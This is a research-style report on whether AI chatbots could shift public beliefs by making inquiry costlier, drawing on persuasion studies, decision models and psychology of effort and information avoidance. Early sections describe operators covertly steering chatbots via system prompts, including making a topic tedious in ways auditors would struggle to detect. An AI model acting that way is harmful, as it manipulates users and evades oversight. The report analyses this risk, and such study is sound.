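# Could AI persuasion work by raising the cost of inquiry?

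## The hypothesis and a model of when people stop looking

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words should come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of text. Companies train these models further to hold conversations, producing chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to write, program and find things out. Because a chatbot can make a case for almost anything, researchers have spent several years measuring how well it changes minds. Much less attention has gone to the possibility that language models might shift what a population thinks without persuading anyone, by making it slower, more tiring or more unpleasant to find out what is true, so that fewer people bother.

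In most studies of AI persuasion, people state their view on a question, talk with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then state their view again. The researchers compare the two answers, or compare the group with a control group that chatted about something else. This report uses "belief-change evaluation" for any test of this kind. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, the two ratings also determined which follow-up question people got. Those whose belief had dropped explained what had persuaded them, and the rest explained what hadn't.

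These evaluations have become very large, and they show strong effects. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its academic partners tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that the best current models beat skilled human persuaders in conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the margin over elite debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points, across nearly 20,000 conversations, but argues that nothing comparable has turned up outside the studies.

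The best field evidence so far is consistent with this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' positions on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the same subject moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

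That is reassuring about persuasion by argument. But the main outcomes measured were attitudes, ratings of the platform and how much people used it. The attitude scale would show no change in someone who finished those eight weeks with the same opinion of basic income but half the inclination to read about it.

### Four links

The hypothesis is a chain, and each link can fail separately.

1. A model raises the cost of inquiry. Inquiry is anything a person does to find out whether a claim is true: searching, reading, asking, checking, thinking it through. Its cost is the time, money, mental effort and unpleasant feeling that this takes.
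2. People then look less.
3. The population ends up with different views, or makes different choices, than it otherwise would have.
4. Belief-change evaluations do not register the difference.

The first link, that AI makes inquiry harder, is the most doubtful. Anyone with a phone can now have a court ruling or a drug trial explained in a minute, so it's quite possible that models mostly make inquiry easier. People might also keep looking despite the extra effort, or look less and still reach the same conclusion.

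Whether the hypothesis describes persuasion depends on the definition. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes the hypothesis entirely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation, meaning influence in pursuit of a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to separate the two. Linch (2026) gives the broadest definition in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an October article for the research organisation Forethought. It includes a loose family of abilities for directed social influence, covering shifts in attention and emotional state as well as belief. One example is manipulating social reality so that certain topics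 become "appealing or aversive to consider".

Making a topic aversive to consider is almost the same as the hypothesis. But Linch's definition also requires that someone shift people's attention to get them to do something. The cost of inquiry can rise even when nobody is trying to get anyone to do anything, so it helps to distinguish three origins of the increase.

A company, government or campaign that runs a chatbot could instruct it to be tedious or vague about one subject through the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. Velez and colleagues put their covert arguments there too. They point out two constraints on operators who persuade covertly. Users who got the covert arguments rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, and an outside auditor can catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in the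 chatbot's replies. An instruction to be dull would probably be harder to catch, since a long-winded answer contains no slanted claim to flag. An auditor would have to compare how helpful the chatbot was across subjects.

*A by-product of training.* Developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and a model could pick up habits from this (long answers, constant hedging, an air of finality) that affect how much its users go on to check. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about ordinary persuasion in *Emergent Persuasion*, which is whether models try to persuade people without being prompted to. Product design can also have effects that presumably nobody intended. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people choosing a live event through a chat window alone searched for longer and were less satisfied with both the search and the event they picked.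 Adding chat to ordinary search filters did no harm.

Enough machine-written text on a subject can bury the part that matters, which is known as flooding. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) points out that AI makes it cheap to produce many differently worded versions of one piece of disinformation, and that the variety defeats filters that look for exact copies. That is a deliberate campaign, but millions of people each publishing a little harmless filler could have a similar effect on a searcher without one.

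No study appears to test the whole chain, but several cover part of it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) used a browser extension to log which web pages people opened while they worked with a chatbot's answers. This is an inquiry outcome, a measure of what people do to find out rather than what they say they believe. *Search or Chat?* (2026) measured both. People learning about a debated topic spent an average of 479 seconds with a chatbot and 329 with a search engine, and the study also recorded whether their attitudes changed. The extra two and a half minutes are hard to interpret. They could be a burden or a sign of interest, and participants rated the two tools about equally efficient. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) bears on whether stated views are a good guide to behaviour. It found that the persuasion strategies that moved attitudes most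 were not reliably the ones that moved behaviour most (a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies, indistinguishable from zero).

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closest to a full test of the hypothesis, but it uses language models instead of people. In its game, MixTalk, one model is the sender and the other is the receiver. The sender has private information, such as the facts behind an insurance claim, and writes a message that mixes checkable and uncheckable statements. The receiver has a limited budget for checking, incurs a cost for each check, and loses points for every error in its final estimate. As checking gets easier or harder, senders shift between fabricating, exaggerating and leaving things out. The game therefore includes both persuasion and a cost of inquiry, but it doesn't let the sender raise that cost, which is the behavior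 the hypothesis concerns. The published rules set the cost of each check, and the sender can only work around it.

### When looking is worth it

Why should a higher cost make people look less? Economists have a simple rule for this. A person looks when

S × (q − m) > c.

S is the stake, or how much better off the person is for being right than for being wrong. The person's chance of being right is q after looking and m without looking, and c is the cost of looking. The left-hand side is the value of inquiry, or how much the person expects looking to improve their decision. If a wrong choice would cost someone $100, and an hour's reading would raise their chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 90%, the reading is worth up to $30.

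Looking has value only if some possible result would change the choice. Suppose a person is already 95% sure of a claim and could consult a source that is right 90% of the time. Even if the source contradicted the claim, the person should still be 68% sure of it and would make the same choice. So q equals m, and the value of inquiry is zero, however easy the source is to consult.

The political version of the rule goes back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A voter's stake in voting correctly is the importance of the election multiplied by the tiny chance that their vote decides it. Staying uninformed is then a sensible use of a busy person's time, which is called rational ignorance. Similarly, in commerce, the seller of the worse of two products gains whenever comparing them takes the buyer more effort than the difference is worth, so that seller has a reason to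 make comparison difficult.

Downs's voter also shows a weakness in the hypothesis. Raising c changes the behaviour only of people who value inquiry at more than the old cost but less than the new one. If nearly everyone already values it at less than the old cost, there is little inquiry left to deter. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume relatively little political news, with or without AI, which gives this worry some support. If so, the effect should be easier to find on questions that many people look into, such as a diagnosis, a large purchase or a choice of school, than on tax policy.

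In the 1990s the economist Christopher Sims began a second line of work, rational inattention; *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) credits his papers of 1998, 2003 and 2006 with starting two decades of such models. The main change is that people choose what to attend to and how closely, rather than just whether to look, and closer attention costs more. Taking in a document can therefore be costly even when it is free, public and one click away. These models suit the question of AI persuasion because a chatbot seldom hides anything, so any cost it imposes is mostly one of attention.

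### What people do when information gets dearer

Sourav Bhattacharya, John Duffy and Sun-Tak Kim ran what is probably the cleanest laboratory test of the rule. In *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2016), they put students at the University of Pittsburgh into small groups and gave each group a red jar or a blue one, unseen. Each student could pay to draw one ball, whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time. Everyone then voted on the colour of the jar, and if the majority was right each member earned 100 points. Written out, the condition for buying a ball was

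(x − ½) × p ≥ c / M,

where M is the prize, x the accuracy of the ball, ½ the chance of guessing right without it, and p the chance that one's own vote decides the outcome. Multiply through by M and it is the rule above, with M × p as the stake. Downs's point about the single vote is built in.

In groups of three, theory predicts that everyone buys information at a price of 5 or 8 points and nobody does at 25. The students bought it 69.5% of the time at 5 points, 58.2% at 8 and 27.2% at 25. Only the second drop was too large to be explained by chance. Groups also made more mistakes as they bought less information, correctly identifying their jar 68.5% of the time at 5 points, 64.5% at 8 and 56% at 25. Each price was tested on only 24 students.

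The rule predicts that students will abruptly stop buying once the price exceeds what a ball is worth to them, but their purchases fell gradually as the price rose. With three voters, one vote decides at most half the time, so a ball was worth at most 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 points, or 20 to a student who forgot about the other two voters. When the price was 25 points, students still bought a ball more than a quarter of the time, so some inquiry continued at a price where the rule predicts none. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to ordinary error combined with a dislike of risk.

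*Costly Communication in Groups* (Wilson, 2014) found much the same slope with 220 students at New York University. They worked in groups of five, each holding a private hint of known strength, and could pay to hear what the others had to report. Before seeing the hint, each student stated how sure of the answer they would have to be to stop listening. This cutoff directly measures m, the point at which a person feels right enough without looking. When the price of listening rose from 5 points to 25, against 100 for a correct choice, the average cutoff fell from 71% to 60%. In theory it should have fallen from 83% to 51%, so students listened too little when listening was cheap and too much when it was expensive. These figures are for groups in which sending messages was cheap; where sending was expensive, the cutoff fell even less.

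A third set of experiments, reported in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), supports the theory only in part. People adjusted their attention to what was at stake, as the theory predicts, but not in the way its usual formula predicts. That formula assumes that the cost of attention grows in proportion to the amount of uncertainty it removes.

Taken together, these experiments support the claim that people look less when the cost of looking rises, and they suggest that an estimate based on the bare rule will exaggerate the drop. But the two experiments that varied the cost of information set it in points, and participants knew the amount in advance. In daily life, if a chatbot made a topic tiresome, the cost would be time and boredom, and nobody would tell people in advance how much to expect.

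### A worked example

Suppose everyone in a population gives a true claim a 60% chance of being true. Without looking, each person expects to be right 60% of the time (m = 0.6). Looking produces a signal that is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9). People differ in how much they care about being right, with stakes spread evenly from 0 to 20. Since looking raises the chance of being right by 0.3, a person looks when their stake is larger than c / 0.3, where c is the cost of inquiry.

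Raising the cost of inquiry from 1.5 to 4.5 raises the threshold from 5 to 15 and reduces the share of people who look from 75% to 25%.

People who look revise their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. An accurate signal raises their belief in the truth from 60% to 93%, while a misleading signal, which one in ten of them gets, lowers it to 14%. On average, those who look end up at about 85%, and those who don't stay at 60%. Average belief across the whole population is about 79% when the cost of looking is 1.5 and about 66% when it is 4.5. Tripling the cost therefore lowers average belief in a true claim by about 13 points without anyone arguing for anything.

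With the same numbers, the result is worse when a falsehood starts out ahead. If everyone initially gives a false claim a 60% probability, average belief falls to 32% when inquiry is easy, but only to 51% when it is hard.

Raising the cost of inquiry affects choices less consistently than beliefs. For the true claim, everyone who doesn't look bets on it and is right, while one in ten of those who look is misled, so the higher cost produces more correct bets on that question. Over many questions, it produces fewer. If 60% of the claims that people hold with 60% confidence are true, the share of correct choices falls from 82.5% to 67.5% as the cost rises. A researcher who followed choices on a single question where the claim was true could conclude that the higher cost had helped.

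The example also shows what it can mean for this kind of influence to work "without changing beliefs". People end up with different beliefs from those they would have had, but not through argument or at the moment of contact. Those who never looked would answer 60% in surveys taken just before and just after the cost of inquiry rose. The surveys wouldn't detect the influence because they can't show what the same people would have believed had they become better informed.

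### Three levers

Besides raising c, a language model could plausibly affect the rule's two other terms. In the example, changing either one can also stop people looking, even if the cost stays at its original value of 1.5.

One is to lower the q that people *expect*. Suppose people think the source is right only 70% of the time, perhaps after hearing repeatedly that the experts are divided or that every outlet has an agenda. The gap between q and m shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold rises to 15, and again only 25% look. Average belief in the truth falls to about 63%, lower than under the tripled cost, because those who still look get the same good signal but trust it less.

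The remaining way to reduce looking is to offer an easy substitute for it, which raises m. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes how this could happen when users get a processed answer, which discourages them from looking up different sources and comparing them. Suppose an effortless answer leaves everyone 80% confident in whatever it says. The gap is again 0.1 and 25% of people again look, but this time the outcome depends on the answer.

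| Change to the example | Cost (c) | Expected q | m | Share who look | Average belief in the true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 75% | 79% |
| Looking costs more | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 25% | 66% |
| Looking seems less useful | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25% | 63% |
| Free answer, correct | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% | 83% |
| Free answer, wrong | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% | 31% |

With a correct answer, the population ends up better informed than it started, even though people do two thirds less inquiry. Less looking is therefore not a harm in itself, and a study that found people opening fewer sources would still need to show that they ended up worse informed. The free answer is also a less pure case than the others, because reading it changes people's beliefs directly, and an ordinary belief-change evaluation would detect that change. The evaluation would miss the checking that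 people no longer do when the answer is wrong.

Free information also doesn't always displace costly information. In the experiments behind *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, people bought more information in the present when they were promised free information later. Timing seems to matter, but the simple rule leaves it out because it describes one decision at one moment.

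### Costs on everything and costs on one side

The cost considered so far applies to inquiry regardless of what it would find. Such a cost keeps people at their starting views. It doesn't push them toward any particular belief, but it protects whichever one was ahead when the cost rose, as with the false claim that stayed at 51%. That might suit an incumbent or an established brand.

Making only one side's evidence harder to get or read can shift people's beliefs toward the other side. Suppose people think a claim is 60% likely to be true, and there are two documents about it. Read alone, the supporting document triples the odds in the claim's favour, and the critical one cuts them to a third. People who read both documents or neither end at 60%. But if only the critical document is hard to find or painful to read, people who give up on it and read just the supporting one end at 82%, even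 though they looked into the claim and everything they read may have been accurate.

A careful reader who knows that a critical document exists but is hard to get could correct for this by giving less weight to the easy one. Mahmud and colleagues recall a classic result from the economics of disclosure: when evidence is reliable and easy to produce, silence looks suspicious, so people gradually disclose the facts. When checking is hard, silence is less suspicious, because it may mean either that someone has something to hide or only that the evidence was difficult to obtain. Making one side's evidence harder to check should therefore sway people most when they mistake the added difficulty for the ordinary difficulty of the subject.

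## When thinking is tiring: research on effort costs

The students in Pittsburgh and New York gave up points to get information. A chatbot that made a subject tedious would instead require more mental work, which would deter inquiry only if people want to avoid such work. Psychologists have long assumed that they do. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", under which an animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually learns to choose the one that takes less work. But Hull's law describes choices, and until recently few researchers had checked whether thinking hard feels bad.

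### How unpleasant is thinking?

David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, checked this using data collected for other purposes. Engineers who test a cockpit display or a surgical tool often give their volunteers a short questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. On one item, volunteers rate how hard they had to work, and on another, how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. David and colleagues gathered 170 studies that reported both ratings, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people. The tasks included flying simulated fighter missions and finding the way around a virtual Paris railway station.

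People rated effort and negative feeling on 100-point scales, and each extra point of effort was associated with 0.85 points more negative feeling. Most of the tasks were not very unpleasant, with negative feeling averaging about 35.

The researchers expected exceptions and tested 15 features of the tasks and the people, such as education, work experience, feedback, freedom to decide how to do the task, and whether the result mattered to anyone. Only region made a detectable difference. The link was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, though still clear. David and colleagues suggest that long hours of schoolwork may accustom people to effort, but they can't rule out that words like "annoyed" mean different things in translation.

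These data contain no sign that educated people, or people working on something important, are immune to the unpleasantness of thinking. However, the comparison by education was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference.

The data also can't show that effort causes the bad feeling, because nobody varied the effort experimentally. People who felt bad may have inferred that the task was hard. Most participants received the same payment however demanding their task was, so those with hard tasks may have been annoyed about the pay. And the questionnaire doesn't cover boredom, which is probably the main feeling a long-winded chatbot would produce.

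### Putting a price on effort

Researchers can also measure effort costs by watching what people do to avoid effort. In a demand-selection task, people repeatedly choose between an easier and a harder stream of work. Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2019) ran one online with 811 people for *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*. On each of 300 rounds, a person picked one of two coloured patches and a number appeared. If the number was yellow, they said whether it was odd or even. If it was blue, they said whether it was above or below five. The question switched 90% of the time behind one patch and 10% of the time behind the other. Switching takes effort, but nobody told the participants that the patches differed or paid them more for choosing either one.

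Participants picked the easier patch 65% of the time. Fear of mistakes probably explains little of this, since they answered 93% of the questions correctly behind the harder patch, compared with 95% behind the easier one. People with higher IQ scores avoided the harder patch slightly more, so a preference for easy work doesn't seem to be a sign of struggling with hard work.

How strongly people prefer easier work depends on how different the options are. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, participants chose the easier of two quite different visual tasks 87% of the time. But in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, participants were largely indifferent when the two levels of difficulty were close. A chatbot that made a subject only slightly harder to investigate might therefore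 deter almost nobody.

Effort discounting measures the cost of mental effort in money. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, used a memory task called the *n*-back. Letters appear one at a time, and the person says whether each matches the letter shown *n* places earlier. One-back is easy, but four-back requires keeping a constantly changing list in mind. After practising, participants chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the easiest level for less. The smaller offer started at $1 and went up or down after each choice until the two options were about equally attractive. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers then picked one at random and had participants repeat the level they had chosen for the money offered.

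For 25 younger adults, doing the four-back task for $2 was worth about the same as doing the one-back task for 98 cents, so they would give up about $1.02 to avoid the harder task. The 25 older adults would give up about $1.60. Harder levels remained less attractive after the researchers accounted for slower responses and more errors. These sums are estimates of part of c, the cost of looking in the decision rule.

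Individuals differed widely from the average. Some chose the easy level almost regardless of how much money they gave up, while others always chose the hard one. If a model made a subject take more effort, it would put off some people and leave others unaffected. The older adults' results suggest that age might matter too, but a sample of 25 volunteers is weak evidence.

This evidence supports the opposing case as much as the hypothesis, because the experiments show that people respond to effort but not whether language models increase or reduce it.

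### Being worn out

Disliking effort is different from being tired. A person can dislike a task from the first minute, or expect to dislike it and never start. Tiredness builds up with work, and it could in principle make people worse at thinking as well as less willing to do it.

The best-known theory of this kind, ego depletion, dates from 1998. It treats self-control as a limited supply, so someone who uses it on one task has less for the next. If that were right, a single demanding conversation with a chatbot might leave people less able to check what it told them.

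The evidence that exerting self-control makes people do worse afterwards is weaker than it once looked. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their own meta-analysis of published studies put the effect at 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who has just exerted self-control does worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Other researchers found signs of bias in the smaller studies, and after they corrected for it the effect was close to zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, which found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

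Defenders of the theory blamed the task, in which participants had to spot the letter "e" according to a complicated rule. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that in the original version people first crossed out every "e" until it became a habit and then had to break it. The replication had dropped the habit-forming step. According to *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, proponents had suggested other tasks, but the organisers had rejected them.

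Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet these objections. They asked specialists in ego depletion to nominate tasks, restored the habit-forming step, and recruited 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Some participants crossed out letters under the new rule for eight minutes, then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pen. Two of the three figures were impossible to trace this way, and participants could ring a bell when they wanted to quit. Others spent five minutes writing a story without the letters A or N, then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. Control groups did easier versions of the first task.

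The overall effect was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. People in the harder conditions reported more fatigue (a difference of 0.24) but performed about as well as everyone else. Writing without the letters A or N felt far more effortful than writing normally, but it didn't make the estimates worse.

One result that might matter for inquiry is that people who had done the harder crossing-out gave up on the figures slightly sooner, a difference of 0.15. Working on a puzzle that may have no solution is a bit like looking into an unclear public question, and more like it than guessing at watermelon seeds is. But this was one of several measures, and the plausible range for the effect extends almost to zero.

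Dang came to suspect that the replications had made people work too briefly. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had participants spend 30 to 40 minutes looking away from targets that appeared on a screen, suppressing the reflex to look at them. Participants then had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35. In the essay *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a proponent who advised on one of the replications similarly argues that depletion is a kind of fatigue, so a quick experiment will miss it. If duration matters, the effect should grow as people keep working, but the online experiment in *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) found no evidence of depletion.

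Research on long mental work provides somewhat better evidence of an effect on decisions, and it doesn't depend on the idea of a limited supply. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) gave one group 60 to 90 minutes of taxing work while another watched relaxing videos. The work made people's economic choices less stable. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects With a Pragmatic Framework* reports that after long work people rely more on the general picture and jump to conclusions, though it draws partly on the contested depletion studies.

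Inquiry probably depends more on willingness than on ability. Theories of fatigue predict that tired people will demand a larger reward for the same effort. As of 2018, researchers had found this shift after physical fatigue and lack of sleep but not after mental fatigue, according to *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*. Some later evidence suggests that it also follows mental fatigue. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* (2026) describes research that linked a full day of mental work to changes in how people allocate effort and to chemical changes in the front of the brain.

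In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (2021), Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues studied physical effort and found that fatigue rises and falls from moment to moment, and that it lowers people's willingness to work for a reward. In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* (2026), fatigue depended on exertion rather than elapsed time, and rest didn't add to it.

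So an ordinary conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to tire anyone. People in *Search or Chat?* spent about eight minutes with a chatbot, roughly as long as the tasks that had almost no effect in the replication by Vohs and colleagues. Half an hour of unbroken concentration might be more tiring, but chatbot users can rest or leave at any time.

The hypothesis only requires people to stop inquiring, though, and they can do that without being exhausted. If someone closes the window because a chatbot is tedious, their dislike of effort is enough to explain it. If tiredness contributes, it may be mainly because people often come to public questions at the end of a working day, when a small extra effort could put them off more easily. That would be a different process from the drop in persistence that some researchers have found after people receive help from AI.

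### Why people play chess

One objection to treating effort as a cost is that people seek it out, as millions do when they play chess for fun. Psychologists use the term "effort paradox" for the finding that people tend to avoid effort, yet at least some seem to enjoy it some of the time.

One explanation is that people learn to like effort when it is rewarded. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which some rats had to run an alley five times for each reward and others only once. The first group later put more effort into an unrelated task, pressing a lever. People also differ in their "need for cognition", or how much they seek out and enjoy hard thinking. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* links a high score on this trait to choosing harder versions of the *n*-back.

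Most people may not choose tasks by their difficulty. In one experiment in *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making*, participants could choose among three types of task at two levels of difficulty. Only about 20% made choices that tracked difficulty. Another 21% ranked the types of task consistently, and 24% more may have been favouring one type. If people approach public questions the same way, whether they look into monetary policy could depend more on how interesting they find it than on how laborious a chatbot makes it.

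Effort can also make people value its result more. People tend to infer that a goal was worthwhile if they went through something unpleasant to reach it, and they value furniture more if they assembled it themselves. Someone who spends an evening working out whether a claim is true might likewise hold on to the conclusion more firmly than someone who read it in a summary.

David and colleagues reply that people may choose demanding activities despite the effort rather than because of it. A chess player likes winning and getting better, and those rewards outweigh the unpleasantness of concentrating. On this account, people with a high need for cognition care more about such rewards, or get them more often, but may still find the thinking unpleasant. David and colleagues say they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. They also admit it would be hard to test, because a task with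 more rewards and a task with less unpleasant effort could feel much the same to the person doing it.

If the reply is right, extra effort makes an activity less attractive even to people who love it, unless the effort brings extra rewards, as playing a stronger chess opponent does. Reading through five paragraphs of qualifications to find a chatbot's answer brings no extra rewards, and an enthusiast would have as much reason as anyone to resent it. But enthusiasts should still keep looking longer than other people, because they have more enjoyment to offset the added effort.

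### Epistemic exhaustion

Satta (2024), in *Epistemic Exhaustion and the Retention of Power*, defines epistemic exhaustion as mental fatigue from trying to work out, hold on to or communicate what one believes when conditions make this especially hard. The typical case is a task that has become much harder or more unpleasant than it needs to be. Studying for a difficult exam is less typical, because the difficulty lies in the subject. Under the hypothesis, a model could make inquiry needlessly hard or unpleasant in the same way.

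Satta separates the tasks because people can tire of one without tiring of another. Working out what one believes involves weighing evidence, looking for more of it and talking things over. Someone who tires of this stops looking and keeps roughly the beliefs they started with.

Holding on to a belief under pressure is a different kind of work. It includes deciding whether to reopen a question you had considered settled, and resisting the urge to doubt something you have good reason to believe. A person worn down by this might give in, and if they did so while talking to a chatbot, an ordinary belief-change evaluation would record it as persuasion. They might instead refuse to discuss the question again, which would end the inquiry but leave their stated belief unchanged.

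The remaining task, communicating beliefs, affects other people's inquiry. Satta gives the example of someone who used to research and correct obviously fake news on Facebook but now scrolls past it. People who later see those posts won't find that person's corrections.

Satta thinks a single frustrating exchange rarely produces this state. It takes repeated exposure over a long time, usually involving many people. Some of the fatigue comes from conversational tactics, such as making more claims than anyone could answer or politely demanding evidence for the most ordinary statement. People also tire from living among many conflicting claims with no widely accepted authority to sort them out. Satta argues that this fatigue tends to protect those who already hold power, because changing things takes energy and shared beliefs.

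Exhaustion doesn't make everyone give up. Satta lists four common responses: trusting one's own side even more, deciding that the truth can't be known, disengaging, and pressing on. Satta thinks disengaging is helpful when the other person doesn't care about the truth, but harmful when the other person is an expert.

Satta's evidence consists of arguments, examples and quotations from people who sound worn out, so it can't show how common the condition is or how much inquiry it prevents. The problems with ego depletion don't count heavily against the account, though, because the Facebook user in the example has plenty of capacity left. After many failures, they have concluded that a correction is unlikely to work and isn't worth the effort, which is more a judgement about effort and benefits than a symptom of fatigue.

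### From letters and numbers to public questions

No one in the effort experiments above had to decide whether to look into a vaccine or a tax. One difference is that this kind of inquiry has a purpose. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* points out that working harder in the classic demand-selection and discounting experiments didn't bring people closer to any goal. Reading about a drug's side effects does bring people closer to a goal, so these experiments may exaggerate how much people avoid effort when they care about the answer.

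A more realistic experiment fits that suspicion. Participants in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (2026) picked a film to watch. They put little effort into choosing when all the films were attractive, and tried harder when good ones were scarcer. Most public questions, unfortunately, are more like choosing between two good films, because people gain little personally from being right.

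Other differences suggest that laboratory experiments understate the problem. Participants in a demand-selection task have to do one job or the other, whereas someone faced with a tedious explanation of pension reform can put off reading it or do something else entirely. In *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* (2026), people minded the most demanding work less when it was in the future. Someone might therefore sincerely intend to read a long report next week, then put it off again when next week comes.

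People may avoid effort more when they notice it. Participants in demand-selection tasks aren't told which option is harder, but *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* notes that several work it out, and that there is some evidence that they then avoid the harder option more. Similarly, a person who learned from experience that one subject always led to a tiresome conversation might stop raising it. It isn't clear which laboratory task, if any, would identify such people in advance. David and colleagues note that the tasks for measuring effort-based choices correlate only weakly with one another, so a person who avoids effort in one may well accept it in another.

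## When knowing is unpleasant: research on information avoidance

Some people decline information that would take almost no effort to get. An investor who hears that the market has fallen may not check their account for a week, although checking takes seconds. Economists and psychologists call this information avoidance. The unpleasant feeling of knowing is part of the cost of inquiry, and a chatbot can't remove it by being quick and clear. If a chatbot made a subject more unpleasant to know about, people might look into it less even though looking had become easier.

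### Declining free information

In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) count a person as avoiding information only if they know it is available and would decline it even if it were free. Someone who has never heard of a medical test isn't avoiding it, and neither is someone who declines it only because of its price. Similarly, someone who closes a tedious chatbot to save effort isn't avoiding information if they would have read a shorter answer.

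Under the decision rule as it stands, free information is at worst useless, so nobody has a reason to refuse it. The usual exception is when ignorance is a strategic advantage. For example, a union leader who never asks the members whether they would accept management's first offer can bargain harder, because nobody knows the answer. Golman and colleagues collect evidence that people also avoid information simply because knowing it would feel bad.

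The decision rule can accommodate this if the cost c has two parts:

S × (q − m) > a + d.

Here a is the time, money and effort of looking, and d is how unpleasant the person expects the knowledge to be. An avoider is someone whose d alone is at least as large as the value of inquiry on the left. Suppose the hour's reading that was worth $30 takes $20 worth of time and effort. A person who doesn't dread the answer reads. A person whose dread amounts to $40 wouldn't read even if it took no time or effort. A person with $15 of dread doesn't read either, because the total is $35, but would if it took no time or effort. The definition doesn't count this last person as an avoider, even though they would have read if they hadn't dreaded the answer. A chatbot that made a subject somewhat more unpleasant could therefore put off people whom Golman and colleagues wouldn't count as avoiders.

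By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that explains a diagnosis in a minute reduces the effort of finding out, but that makes no difference to the person whose dread is valued at $40. Making the explanation tedious wouldn't affect that person either, since they were never going to read it.

When someone turns down an expensive medical test, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the price, a wish not to know, or both. Golman and colleagues add that people may use a cost to justify, to themselves or others, a decision they made for other reasons. A small obstacle could then have a disproportionately large effect by giving people who were already reluctant an acceptable excuse not to look. It could also have no effect on their decision, even if they cite it as the reason.

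### Paying not to know

One way around the problem is to make staying ignorant cost money. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, did this with 194 people, mostly students, and tests for two incurable forms of herpes. HSV-1 causes cold sores, and HSV-2 affects the genitals. According to KPBS (2014), a public broadcaster in San Diego, the students saw graphic pictures that made clear which was worse. Claremont Graduate University (2014) reports that the researchers had already drawn blood when they offered $10 for taking each test, so nobody could avoid the needle by declining.

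Golman and colleagues report that 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid the HSV-1 result and 16% to avoid the HSV-2 result. These figures appear to come from the 96 people who faced this choice before another experiment in the same session. Among all 194 participants, 6.7% (13 people) gave up the money to avoid the HSV-1 result and 11.9% (23 people) to avoid the HSV-2 result, a smaller gap in the same direction.

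Ganguly and Tasoff also let people pay to be tested, and far more did so than paid to avoid testing. About 23% gave up $10 to get the HSV-1 test and 25% to get the HSV-2 test. Even for HSV-2, an incurable sexually transmitted disease, about twice as many people would pay to know as would pay not to know.

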